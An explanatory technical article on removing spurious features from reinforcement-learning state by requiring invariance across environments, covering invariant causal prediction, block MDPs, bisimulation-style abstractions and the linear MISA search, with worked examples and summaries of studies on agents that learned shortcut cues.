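# Invariance across environments for removing spurious features from reinforcement-learning state

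## What is a spurious feature, and why train in several environments?

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. What it learns depends on what accompanied reward during training, and some of those associations are accidents of the training setup. Invariance across environments is an approach to removing them. The designer trains the agent in several versions of one task, which differ in details that should not matter, and keeps only the part of the agent's input whose relation to reward, and to what happens next, is the same in all of them. The idea comes from statistics, where *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) used it to search for the causes of a variable, a procedure called invariant causal prediction. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues,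 2020) applied it to reinforcement learning.

### The basic vocabulary

At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen or the readings of a robot's sensors. The observation includes everything available to the agent at that moment, relevant or not. The agent chooses an action using a rule called its policy, then receives a numerical reward and the next observation. It aims for a high return, which is the total of the rewards over time, usually with less weight on later ones.

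The latent state underlies the observation and is the part of the situation that determines reward and what happens next. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that washes dishes. The latent state includes where the dishes are and how dirty they are, but not the kitchen wallpaper, although the robot's camera records both. An environment is one version of the task. Environments of the same task share the latent state but differ in features like the wallpaper, the lighting or the placement of a sensor. Much of the theory also assumes that each observation comes from exactly one latent state, which makes the task a "block MDP".

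A variable's parents are its direct causes, and its ancestors are all its causes, direct and indirect. The difference matters more in reinforcement learning than in ordinary prediction, as Zhang and colleagues show with CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward. But the return depends on where the cart and pole will be later, so the agent also needs their velocities, which are ancestors of later rewards but not parents of the current one.

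A hidden variable is one that affects reward or the next state but is missing from the observation. An intervention changes how one variable is generated and leaves every other mechanism alone. It can fix the variable's value, as when someone jams a thermometer at 20 degrees, or alter its noise, as when someone swaps the thermometer for a less precise one, and neither change affects the weather. Peters and colleagues treat environments as the results of such interventions. The analyst doesn't need to know which variables the interventions affect, as long as none of them acts directly on the variable being predicted.

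A spurious feature is a part of the observation that predicts reward or the next state in training, but whose relation to them can change between environments. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, similarly call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Their example is an image classifier that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the classifier learns to sort by landscape and fails on a cow on a beach. The correlation between cows and grass is real. A spurious feature need not be weak or coincidental, and it can be the best single predictor in the training data.

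### Agents that learned the wrong cue

The best-known case in reinforcement learning involves the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the game, rewarding them for moving forward, and tested them on 11 unseen levels. They drew saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that an agent's decisions are most sensitive to. The maps highlighted the timer, the scoreboard, clouds and background textures. None of these affects Sonic, but the timer advances as the level proceeds and the background slides backwards as he moves forward, so both correlate with progress and therefore with reward.

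A saliency map alone is weak evidence, so Song and colleagues ran two further tests. An agent shown only the scoreboard still reached a training reward of 5,000, the same level to which they had trained the ordinary agent. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, mean reward on the unseen levels rose from 1052 to 1141 with one network and from 1130 to 1250 with another. These gains of about 10% are larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 40, but test reward stayed far below training reward, so the scoreboard can explain only part of the gap.

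They named the problem observational overfitting, and their model of it is close to the one the invariance methods assume. The rules of the game are the same in every level. Each observation combines a component that depends on the state in the same way in every level (the avatar, the monsters) with one that depends on the state in a way that varies from level to level (the background).

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) later gave a cleaner demonstration in Pong. Its agents first list the objects on the screen and the distances between them, then choose an action with a human-readable decision tree. The tree for Pong compared the heights of the agent's and opponent's paddles and largely ignored the ball. It could do this because the game's code makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay, so the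 heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle correlate at above 99%. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but kept it playing, both their own agents and ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which are related to the saliency maps above, had looked sensible for the deep networks, highlighting the ball and both paddles.

A network may fail on an unfamiliar picture even if it hasn't learned a shortcut, so failure alone doesn't show that it used one. In Pong, the readable tree resolves much of this doubt, and so does another experiment. The researchers removed the opponent from the agent's input and trained again. The new agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible, so the task had never required the cue.

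In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended the test to a range of Atari games and to changes that make a game easier. In their Pong variant, the opponent's paddle freezes while the ball travels towards the agent. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. A DQN agent, which learns the value of each action, dropped from 19 to −15, and a PPO agent, which adjusts its policy directly, dropped from 18 to −15. IMPALA, a distributed training method with a more elaborate network, started out much weaker but dropped only from 9 to 6, a change within the uncertainty of the scores. The size of the failure therefore depends on the learner. People who had practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes scored higher on the altered version in 13 of 15 games, including Pong.

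Language models can also learn to rely on spurious features. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, for which web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running code helps. They attached an irrelevant cue to every factual question, in one case a tag that resembles an entry in a web index. When they later attached that tag to school mathematics problems, the model's search rate was 40.1%, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Accuracy was similar with and without the tag (83.0% and 84.4%), so scoring only the final answers would not have revealed the problem.

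Yang and colleagues also found that the shortcut formed only for search, which the model had learned to use well. Matching cues for the code tool, where training had brought little improvement, had no clear effect. They then varied how reliably a cue went with its task, using an instruction about answer format as the cue. When at least 80% of the training questions with the cue were factual, the cue raised the search rate on hard mathematics problems by 12 points or more, after rounding. At 70% and below, the effect was at most about 2 points. Including some training data in which the cue appears with other tasks may therefore weaken a shortcut without any special method. However, the data were synthetic and each setting had a single training run, so the exact threshold is unreliable.

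The problem also arises without reward. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to imitate demonstrations of two groups of tasks, one always seen from the left and the other always from the right. When the views were swapped, the baseline policy never completed the task it was instructed to do. It retained its skill but applied it to the wrong task, scoring 0.73 on a measure of how far it carried out the task paired with that camera view in training.

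Reinforcement learning is distinctive in that an agent's own behaviour can create the misleading link. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) calls this policy confounding. The policy influences both past and future observations, so a feature can come to predict reward only along the agent's usual trajectories. The timer in Sonic is plausibly useful partly for this reason, since an agent that always runs at the same pace meets the same obstacle at the same second.

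### The gauge example

A small calculation shows why ordinary training picks up such features and what a second environment adds. Suppose an agent has to predict its reward, which is

R = x + U.

Here x is the agent's position, which is in the observation, and U is a gust of wind, which is not. The gust has mean 0 and variance 1. The observation also contains the reading of a gauge that responds to the gust:

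g = cU + N,

where N is noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and c is the gain of the gauge. Position, gust and noise are independent of one another. In one training environment the gain is 1, in the other it is 2, and each supplies half of the data.

The parents of the reward are the position and the gust. The gauge is not a parent, because breaking it would not change the reward, but it is still informative because the gust affects both the gauge and the reward. Changing the gauge's gain is an intervention on the gauge, somewhat broader than fixing its value or altering its noise. Peters and colleagues allow such changes provided that the target's distribution given its causal predictors stays the same.

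Pooled training means ordinary training on the data of all environments together, with no use of the labels that mark which environment each data point came from. In this case it amounts to least squares regression of R on x and g. Because the position is independent of everything else, its coefficient comes out at 1, and what remains is to predict U by some multiple wg of the reading. At gain c the prediction misses by

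U − w(cU + N) = (1 − wc)U − wN,

and since U and N are independent with variance 1, the expected squared error is

(1 − wc)² + w².

Averaging this over the two training gains and setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = (average of c) / (average of c² + 1) = 1.5 / 3.5 = 3/7 ≈ 0.43.

A predictor that ignores the gauge predicts R to be x. Its error is U, so its expected squared error is 1 at every gain. The two predictors compare as follows.

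| Gain of the gauge | Squared error of the pooled predictor | Squared error without the gauge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | (4/7)² + (3/7)² = 25/49 ≈ 0.51 | 1 |
| 2 (training) | (1/7)² + (3/7)² = 10/49 ≈ 0.20 | 1 |
| 3 | (−2/7)² + (3/7)² = 13/49 ≈ 0.27 | 1 |
| 0 (gauge disconnected) | 1² + (3/7)² = 58/49 ≈ 1.18 | 1 |
| −1 (gauge wired backwards) | (10/7)² + (3/7)² = 109/49 ≈ 2.22 | 1 |

If we remove the environment with gain 2 and train only with gain 1, the best weight on the gauge is 1/2 and the squared error is 0.5, half the error from using the position alone. More data from this environment would only confirm that weight, because it is correct there. Nothing in the data shows that the gauge is less dependable than the position. Peters and colleagues make the general point that if all environments are identical and the variables are jointly Gaussian, every subset of the predictors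 passes as invariant, so comparing environments rules none of them out.

When a separate regression is fitted in each environment, the weight on the position is 1 both times, but the weight on the gauge is 0.5 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. This difference is the only sign that the gauge is unreliable, and pooling the data removes it. The total training error would not reveal the problem either, because the pooled weight of 0.43 does almost as well in each environment as that environment's own best weight. Its error is 0.51 rather than 0.50 in one and 0.204 rather than 0.200 in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore object to the habit of shuffling data from different sources before training, because it destroys the information about what varies between the sources.

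Their regression example shows how heavily a model can rely on an unstable variable. A variable X₁ causes the target Y, and Y causes X₂. The noise variance for both X₁ and Y is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Least squares on both variables gives X₁ and X₂ weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Regressing on X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both. Pooled training relies almost entirely on X₂, which is an effect of Y and stops predicting it once someone intervenes on X₂.

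The relation between feature and target has to stay the same across environments, but the distribution of the feature can change. If the agent tended to start further to the right in one environment than in the other, the distribution of positions would differ, but position would still predict reward in the same way. Arjovsky and colleagues warn against methods that look for features with the same distribution in every environment, because these methods can discard a true cause.

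However, dropping the gauge doubles the squared error at gain 1 and multiplies it by about five at gain 2. The pooled predictor is far better than the predictor without the gauge even at gain 3, which never occurred in training. Solving (1 − wc)² + w² = 1 for c shows that it is better at every gain between about 0.23 and 4.44. A designer who expects gains to stay within that range should therefore keep the gauge, even if it is spurious.

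The case for dropping it depends on what may happen outside the range. The pooled predictor's error grows without limit as the gain moves further away in either direction, whereas the invariant predictor's error stays at 1. Arjovsky and colleagues judge predictors by their worst error over all the environments that could arise, and in their regression only the invariant predictor has a finite worst error. The pooled predictor can still have the lower average error. Suppose some fraction of the gauges in use are wired backwards, with gain −1, and the rest are like those in training. The pooled predictor has an average squared error of 0.36 on the normal gauges and 2.22 on the reversed ones, so its overall average exceeds 1 only when more than about 34% of the gauges are reversed.

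## What state should the environments share?

In the gauge example, the designer only had to predict a single reward. An agent also has to predict where its actions will lead, so a feature that doesn't help predict the current reward may still help predict later ones. To decide which features the agent can safely drop, we need a model of how observations arise from latent states and a test of whether a shorter description of the observation loses information the agent needs. Reinforcement learning had both before anyone applied invariant prediction to it.

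### Block MDPs

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which depend only on the present state and action and not on the earlier history. If the observations are images, there are far too many of them to treat each one as a separate state. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, introduced the block MDP for such tasks. With rewards included, it has six parts:

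- S, a finite set of latent states, which the agent never sees directly;
- A, a finite set of actions;
- X, the set of observations, which may be infinite;
- p(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in latent state s leads to latent state s′;
- q(x | s), the emission function, which gives the probability of observation x in latent state s;
- R, the reward function.

On their own, these parts describe a partially observable MDP, in which an agent may be unable to tell which state it is in. Du and colleagues add the assumption that each observation can come from only one latent state. The observations then fall into separate blocks, one per latent state, and there is a decoding function f that maps every observation to the state behind it. The probability of the next observation becomes

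P(x′ | x, a) = q(x′ | f(x′)) · p(f(x′) | f(x), a),

which depends on the present observation x only through f(x). An agent that has learned f can therefore plan with the small set S instead of the huge set X. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a reduction to a tabular MDP, meaning one with few enough states to list in a table.

The assumption is strong. A single image of CartPole violates it, because the image shows the pole's angle but not how fast the pole is turning. Treating several successive frames as one observation usually fixes this. Du and colleagues accept that the assumption looks severe, but note that efficient learning requires it if the reward can depend arbitrarily on the latent state.

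Zhang and colleagues extend the model to several environments that share the same latent states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Only the emission function differs, so q becomes q_e in environment e. In the kitchen example, each q_e puts different wallpaper around the same dishes. The block assumption now also applies across environments, so if the same observation can occur in two of them, it must come from the same latent state in both. Otherwise one picture could mean clean dishes in one kitchen and dirty dishes in another, and no function of the picture would be right in both.

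This condition holds trivially if no observation occurs in more than one environment, but training in some environments might then teach the agent nothing about the others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the problem can be arbitrarily hard in such cases, and they concentrate on cases where the emission functions overlap in a structured way, such as when each observation lists the state variables followed by some irrelevant ones.

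In the basic version, the irrelevant part of the observation is noise that takes a fresh random value at every step. This is unrealistic, since clouds in a video game drift rather than jump about. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a relaxed block MDP, in which the irrelevant part, η, has dynamics of its own:

P_e(x′ | x, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p_e(η′ | s, η).

Only the second factor differs between environments. It contains s, so the irrelevant part η can follow the latent state, as the background in Sonic follows the avatar. But the next latent state s′ does not depend on η, so an irrelevant feature can correlate with reward through s without affecting reward.

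### When can two observations count as one state?

A state abstraction is a function φ that gives each observation a description and treats observations with the same description as one state. It is a model-irrelevance abstraction if, whenever it merges two observations x₁ and x₂, the following hold for every action a:

- Reward condition: R(x₁, a) = R(x₂, a).
- Transition condition: P(G | x₁, a) = P(G | x₂, a) for every group G.

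Here a group G is a set of observations that share a description, and P(G | x, a) is the probability that the next observation is in G. The two merged observations must lead to the same groups with the same probabilities, but the next observations within those groups can differ.

The relation "has the same description as" is then called a bisimulation. Givan, Dean and Greig stated it in this form in 2003, and Li, Walsh and Littman described the corresponding abstraction in 2006 under the name model-irrelevance. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces the underlying idea to Kemeny and Snell's 1960 work on lumpability, which concerns when the states of a random process can be merged so that the merged process's next step still depends only on its present state.

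Consider a machine that is good, worn or broken, with a lamp above it that turns red or green at random and affects nothing. The agent sees the machine's condition and the lamp, so there are six possible observations. It can run the machine or repair it:

| Condition | Reward for running | Effect of running | Reward for repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | becomes worn with probability 0.1 | −1 |
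| Worn | 1 | breaks with probability 0.5 | −1 |
| Broken | 0 | stays broken | −10 |

A repair always makes the machine good. If we ignore the lamp, the six observations form three groups, and both conditions hold. If we also merge "good" and "worn", the reward condition still holds, because their rewards match for each action. But the transition condition fails, because the probability that running the machine leads to "broken" is 0 for a good machine and 0.5 for a worn one.

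This failure greatly reduces reward. An agent that can tell the conditions apart should repair the machine as soon as it is worn. It averages ten runs that earn 1 each and then loses 1 on the repair, for a total of 9 over 11 steps, or 0.82 per step. An agent that cannot tell them apart, and so runs the machine until it breaks, averages twelve such runs and then loses 10, for a total of 2 over 13 steps, or 0.15 per step.

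*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives a refinement algorithm for finding the coarsest grouping (the one with the fewest groups) that satisfies both conditions. In this example, we can start with the groups that the reward condition allows, {good, worn} and {broken}. We then split any group whose members have different probabilities of reaching some group, and repeat until nothing needs splitting. One split separates "good" from "worn", and the procedure stops. Keeping all six observations separate also satisfies both conditions, even though it isn't the coarsest grouping, so a model-irrelevance abstraction may still contain irrelevant features.

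Looser criteria allow more states to be merged, but they can make the resulting policy suboptimal. Walsh, Li and Littman compare five criteria in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Under model-irrelevance, the best policy for the merged states is also the best policy for the original task. The loosest criterion, which merges states whenever the same action is best in both, lacks this guarantee. In their grid world, it keeps only the horizontal coordinate, and standard planning with that coordinate alone gives a suboptimal policy.

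In continuous tasks the test has the opposite fault, because it separates two observations if their rewards differ even slightly. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) therefore replaces the yes-or-no test with a bisimulation metric, which adds the difference in reward to a distance between the distributions of next states.

To compare observations from different environments, Zhang and colleagues treat all the environments as one large MDP in which the agent cannot move from one environment to another. Merging observations from two different kitchens then has to satisfy the same two conditions. In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) states the transition condition for this case as a requirement that if observations from two environments have the same description, their successors must too. In a block MDP, the decoding function f satisfies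 this condition because reward and transitions depend only on the latent state. The environments can therefore share the latent state, but the agent still has to find it without knowing f.

### Why keep the ancestors of the reward?

Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues gives such a state when the observation is a list of separate variables, x = (x₁, …, x_k). Let S contain the variables that determine the reward and all their ancestors, including ones that influence them only over several time steps. By the theorem, keeping only the variables in S gives a model-irrelevance abstraction in every environment.

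The approach makes three assumptions beyond those of a standard MDP. First, the task has block structure. Second, the components of the next observation are independent of each other given the current observation, so each variable's parents all belong to the previous step. Third, each environment results from an intervention on a single variable that is not an ancestor of the reward.

The proof checks the two conditions in turn. Suppose that two observations agree on every variable in S.

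1. They agree on S_R, which is part of S, so they have the same expected reward for every action.
2. Any parent of a variable in S is also an ancestor of the reward, so it is already in S. The next values of the variables in S therefore depend only on the action and the present values of S.
3. Because the components are independent, the probability of the next observation splits into two factors:

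   P_e(x′ | x, a) = h(x′_S | x_S, a) · P_e(x′_rest | x, a).

A group consists of all observations with the same values on S, so we find its probability by summing over the remaining variables. The second factor sums to 1, which leaves h(x′_S | x_S, a). This is the same for both observations, so the transition condition holds. The interventions affect only variables outside S, so h is the same function in every environment.

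CartPole shows why the parents of the reward would not be enough. A description with only the cart's position and the pole's angle meets the reward condition. But two observations can have the cart in the same place and the pole leaning 10 degrees to the right, while in one the pole is falling outwards at 100 degrees per second and in the other it is swinging back at the same speed. A fiftieth of a second later, the angle is about 12 degrees in the first case and 8 in the second. The two observations have the same description but lead to different groups, so the transition condition fails. Adding the velocities of the cart and the pole fixes this, because the four variables and the action determine the next values of all four.

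Other predictions may need fewer variables. *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds on Theorem 1 by using a separate abstraction for each variable of the next observation. Each abstraction keeps only the parents of its variable. A model can then predict the cart's next position from its present position and velocity and ignore the pole, even though the policy needs all four variables.

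The set S can also contain more detail than the task requires. Suppose a robot chases a moving target along a line, the movement of each doesn't depend on its position, and the reward depends only on the distance between them. Both positions are ancestors of the reward, so by the theorem S includes both. But the signed difference between the positions would satisfy both conditions on its own. Selecting from the given variables cannot produce this coarser description because the difference is not one of them.

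The theorem's conclusion can still hold without the independence assumption, provided the next values of S depend only on the present values of S and the action. In step 3, we can replace the second factor with the probability of the remaining variables given x′_S, x and a, which still sums to 1. This matters because many spurious features copy the latent state within the same step, which can violate the assumption. For example, if the avatar in a game moves partly at random and the background follows it immediately, their next positions are dependent even given the present observation.

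The restriction on interventions matters more. Suppose that in a second factory, a worn machine breaks with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. The machine's condition is still the right description within each factory, but the transition condition fails across the two because "worn" leads to "broken" with different probabilities. Zhang and colleagues note that invariant causal prediction would still find the correct variables, but those variables would no longer give a model-irrelevance abstraction for the environments taken together. The restriction also conflicts with invariant causal prediction, which needs interventions on the ancestors to identify them from data.

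### Does the gauge belong in the state?

Theorem 1 does not cover the gauge example, because the gust affects the reward and is missing from the observation. The example has no later steps, so only the reward condition applies. If the gust and the gauge's noise are Gaussian, the expected reward given position x and reading g is x + 0.5g at gain 1 and x + 0.4g at gain 2, with the same weights as in the separate regressions.

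In the environment with gain 1, two observations with x = 0 and readings of 2 and −2 have expected rewards of 1 and −1, so a model-irrelevance abstraction for this environment must not merge them. It therefore has to keep the gauge, and the same is true at gain 2.

But keeping the gauge does not give a state that the environments can share. The observation with x = 0 and g = 2 has an expected reward of 1 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. An abstraction gives an observation the same description in every environment, so no abstraction of these observations, not even the full observation, satisfies the reward condition for both environments together.

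Invariant prediction gives a different answer because it requires only that the relation between description and reward be the same across environments, and allows the description to leave out useful information. Given the position alone, the reward has mean x and variance 1 at both gains. The predictor shared by all environments therefore uses the position and drops the gauge, which a model-irrelevance abstraction for either environment would have to keep.

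The information it gives up can be useful to an agent. Suppose the agent, at position 0, chooses between sailing, for a reward equal to the gust U, and staying in harbour, for a reward of 0. If it sails whenever the gauge reading is positive, its reward averages 0.28 per decision at gain 1 and 0.36 at gain 2. If it ignores the gauge, its reward averages 0 whatever it does. But if someone wires the gauge backwards, so that the gain is −1, sailing on positive readings averages −0.28 per decision.

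The two notions agree if we add the gust to the observation. The reward is then exactly x + U, so the gauge reading adds no further information. Separate regressions in the two environments give position and gust a weight of 1 and the gauge a weight of 0. The description (x, U) satisfies the reward condition within each environment and across the two, so the agent can drop the gauge under both notions. The same holds under block structure in general, because once a description contains the latent state, the rest of the observation adds no information about the reward or the next state in any environment.

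An older approach to transfer, from Walsh and colleagues, would have kept the gauge in the original example. It finds the variables that matter in each of several source tasks, then keeps any variable that mattered in at least one of them when the agent moves to a new task. The agent therefore doesn't drop a variable that only some tasks need, but it also keeps a variable that matters in every training task even if its relation to reward keeps changing.

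Proposition 2 of Zhang and colleagues gives a lower bound on the error when block structure fails and different latent states produce the same observation. Fix a policy, and let V be the value of the latent state under it, meaning the expected return from there. For any estimate of V that uses only the observation X,

average absolute error ≥ δ · (H(V | X) − 1) / log₂|V|.

Here δ is the smallest gap between two different values, |V| is the number of different values, and H(V | X) is the uncertainty about the value, in bits, after the agent sees the observation. The average is over environments and states. The bound follows from Fano's inequality, which limits how often anyone can guess a quantity correctly from incomplete information.

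Suppose four latent states with values 0, 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely and look identical. The remaining uncertainty is 2 bits, so the bound is 1 × (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The best estimate is 1.5, which is wrong by 1 on average. With only two such states, with values 0 and 1, the remaining uncertainty is 1 bit and the bound falls to 0, although every estimate is still wrong by at least 0.5 on average. The bound is therefore uninformative in the simplest ambiguous case, where one observation could come from either of two equally likely states.

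More training data cannot remove this kind of error, because the missing information is not in the observation. In the gauge example, even the best predictor for a single environment has an expected squared error of 1/(c² + 1). Telling the agent which environment it is in would let it weight the gauge correctly in each training environment, but would not supply the right weight for a gauge with an unfamiliar gain.

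## How does invariant causal prediction choose state variables?

A designer who knows the causal graph of a task can apply Theorem 1 directly by keeping only the ancestors of the reward. The graph is usually unknown, but designers can use invariant causal prediction (ICP) to look for direct causes in data. ICP takes a target variable such as the reward, a list of candidate predictors, and data in which each point is labeled with its environment. It returns a set of candidates that, at a chosen level of confidence, contains only direct causes of the target. Zhang and colleagues run ICP repeatedly to get from the direct causes of the reward to its ancestors.

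### The invariance assumption and how to test it

Call the target Y and the candidates X₁, …, X_p. Peters and colleagues assume that for some set S* of the candidates, the same equation holds in every environment:

Y = (sum of γ_k X_k over the variables in S*) + ε.

The weights γ_k and the distribution of the noise ε must be the same in every environment, and ε must be independent of the variables in S*. The candidates can have any distribution, and it can change between environments.

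The parents of Y form such a set if the relations are linear, no intervention acts on Y, and the noise in Y is independent of the noise in its ancestors. In the gauge example, the gust is a hidden parent of the reward, but it can serve as ε because it is independent of the position and its distribution never changes. S* therefore contains only the position. A gust that also pushed the agent would violate the independence assumption.

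The analyst doesn't know S*, so ICP tests every subset S of the candidates. The null hypothesis is that S satisfies the conditions above. In practice, Peters and colleagues test a weaker hypothesis, that regressing Y on the variables in S separately in each environment gives the same coefficients and the same variance of the residuals (the prediction errors) every time. This follows from the original hypothesis but doesn't imply it, because noise can have the same variance in two environments but a different shape.

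They propose two ways to run the test:

- The coefficient test takes each environment in turn, fits a regression to the data from all the others, and predicts Y in the environment left out. If the errors are larger than noise and sampling variation can explain, it rejects S. The calculation uses Chow's 1960 test and assumes Gaussian noise. To allow for the repeated comparisons, it divides the significance level α by the number of environments.
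- The residual test fits a single regression to the pooled data. It then checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment as in the rest of the data.

The residual test is faster and easier to extend to nonlinear models, but it can miss a change completely. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters, 2017) gives an example in which Y = X + ε for the first 100 observations and Y = −X + ε for the next 100. The pooled slope is about 0, so the residuals are roughly Y, which has the same mean and variance in both halves. The test would accept X as an invariant predictor, even though separate regressions on the two halves would show that its effect has reversed.

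### The gauge example, subset by subset

Suppose the gauge still has gain 1 in the first environment and gain 2 in the second, but the variance of the agent's position is now 1 in the first and 4 in the second. With two candidates, position and gauge, there are four subsets to test.

The weights are the same as before: 1 on the position, and 0.5 or 0.4 on the gauge, whether or not the other variable is included. Leaving out the position adds its variance to the residual. With unlimited data, the regressions give these values:

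| Predictors | First environment | Second environment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | residual variance 2 | residual variance 5 | reject |
| Position | weight 1, residual variance 1 | weight 1, residual variance 1 | keep |
| Gauge | weight 0.5, residual variance 1.5 | weight 0.4, residual variance 4.2 | reject |
| Position and gauge | weights 1 and 0.5, residual variance 0.5 | weights 1 and 0.4, residual variance 0.2 | reject |

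ICP returns the intersection of all the sets it keeps. Here it keeps only one, so the output is the position.

The intersection matters when several sets pass. If the observation also included a coin flip that affects nothing, the set {position, coin} would pass too, with a weight of 0 on the coin in both environments. The intersection of {position} and {position, coin} would contain only position.

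In the last row of the table, the residual variances are more informative than the coefficients. With 100 data points per environment, the difference between 0.5 and 0.4 is only about two standard errors, so comparing only the coefficients could easily miss it. But the residual variances differ by a factor of 2.5, which would almost never happen by chance in samples this size.

### The guarantee

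Suppose that the test rejects a true null hypothesis with probability at most α. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, the output of ICP is a subset of S*. The proof takes three steps:

1. By assumption, the null hypothesis is true for S*.
2. The test therefore accepts S* with probability at least 1 − α.
3. If it accepts S*, then S* is one of the sets in the intersection. An intersection is contained in each of its sets, so every variable in the output belongs to S*.

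ICP may run thousands of tests without correcting for their number, because the proof relies only on the test of S* being correct. In the gauge example, the gauge can enter the output only if the test wrongly rejects {position}. Wrongly accepting a set can only make the output smaller.

Peters and colleagues tested ICP in 100 randomly chosen linear settings, with 1,000 simulated data sets for each. ICP kept its rate of wrong inclusions at or below the intended 5%, whereas every competing method reached 40% or more in some settings. However, ICP was best at recovering the exact set of parents in only 23 settings, while LiNGAM, which uses non-Gaussian noise, was best in 54.

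### When the output is empty

The guarantee limits wrong inclusions but not omissions. An empty output satisfies it trivially, and ICP can return one for three reasons.

First, the environments may not change the target enough. If the position has variance 1 in both environments of the gauge example, the reward has variance 2 in both. The empty set then passes the test along with {position}, and the intersection of the two sets is empty. ICP therefore can't identify the position as a cause, although separate regressions still show that the gauge is unreliable. Peters and colleagues prove that ICP finds every parent if the interventions are sufficiently varied.

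The second is that ICP may accept sets with no variable in common. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, found this when they looked for causes of national fertility rates, with continents as environments and nine candidates. Their nonlinear version of ICP accepted three sets:

- under-five mortality;
- infant mortality, imports and urban population;
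- infant mortality, education spending, exports and GDP per capita.

No variable appears in all three accepted sets, so the output was empty. But infant and under-five mortality are so highly correlated that either can replace the other, and every accepted set contains one of them. Heinze-Deml and colleagues call {infant mortality, under-five mortality} a defining set. If the test accepts the true set of parents, at least one member of every defining set must be a parent, though the data may not show which. The same problem would arise for a robot with two exact position sensors. ICP could accept either sensor alone and so return neither, but the designer would know from the defining set to keep at least one.

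Third, ICP returns the empty set by convention when the test rejects every set. This can happen if someone intervened on the target or if the relations are not linear. The list of accepted sets shows which of the three reasons explains an empty result, so an analyst should check it as well as the output.

### Linear MISA: from direct causes to ancestors

ICP with the reward as target finds direct causes only, and an agent also needs the indirect ones. The linear version of MISA, the method of Zhang and colleagues, searches backwards from the reward. It uses a replay buffer, a store of past observations, actions and rewards, in which every entry carries the label of its environment. The search proceeds as follows:

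1. Run ICP with the reward as target and put the variables it returns in S.
2. For each variable in S that has not yet served as a target, run ICP with its value at the next step as target and the current observation as the list of candidates. Add any new variables to S.
3. Repeat step 2 until no new variables appear, then return S.

Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode has a mistake. It adds variables to S first and then skips any target already in S, so a literal implementation would stop after the reward. They make clear in the text that the search should continue.

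Consider a cart on a track whose observation contains its position, its velocity and the brightness of the camera image. The reward is the position plus noise. At each step, the next position is the current position plus the velocity plus noise, and the next velocity is 0.9 times the current velocity plus a random push from the agent. The next brightness depends on the current position, by an amount that differs between environments. The cart's starting positions and speeds also differ between environments, which gives ICP variation in the causes without changing how the cart moves. If ICP finds all the direct causes each time, the search goes like this:

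| Target | ICP returns | S afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | position | position |
| Next position | position, velocity | position, velocity |
| Next velocity | velocity | position, velocity |

Both variables in S have now been targets, so the search ends. It never adds brightness to S, because brightness affects neither the reward nor the next value of any variable in S. It adds velocity only in the second run, because velocity affects the reward only through the next position.

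Each run of ICP could wrongly include a variable, so Zhang and colleagues lower the level of each run from α to α/n, where n is the number of variables in the observation. The first wrong inclusion must occur in a run whose target is the reward or one of its ancestors. A wrong inclusion requires at least one variable that is not an ancestor of the reward, which leaves at most n − 1 ancestors and therefore at most n such runs. Each of these runs wrongly includes a variable with probability at most α/n, so by a union bound, the probability that any of them does is at most α. For the cart, with n = 3 and α = 0.05, each run uses a level of about 0.017.

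The stricter level makes the test reject fewer sets, which can shrink the output. Omissions also accumulate during the search. If the first run returns nothing, the search ends with an empty state, and if a later run misses a variable, the search may never look for that variable's causes.

Omitting a relevant variable can hurt an agent more than including a spurious one. In the machine example, the agent lost most of its reward when "good" and "worn" were merged, but it would have lost nothing by keeping the lamp. Linear MISA's confidence level limits the chance of keeping the lamp, but not the chance of omitting the machine's condition.

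ICP also does not allow interventions on the target, yet each variable in S becomes a target in turn. Pfister and colleagues point out that anyone who applies ICP to one variable after another must first remove the data from interventions on the current target. This requires knowing which variables each intervention affected. Linear MISA instead passes the whole buffer to every run.

### The cost of the search

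With n variables there are 2ⁿ subsets, and linear MISA may have to test all of them for the reward and again for each variable. That is at most 5 × 16 = 80 tests for CartPole's four variables, but about 22 million for 20 variables. Testing every subset of the thousands of pixels in an image is impossible.

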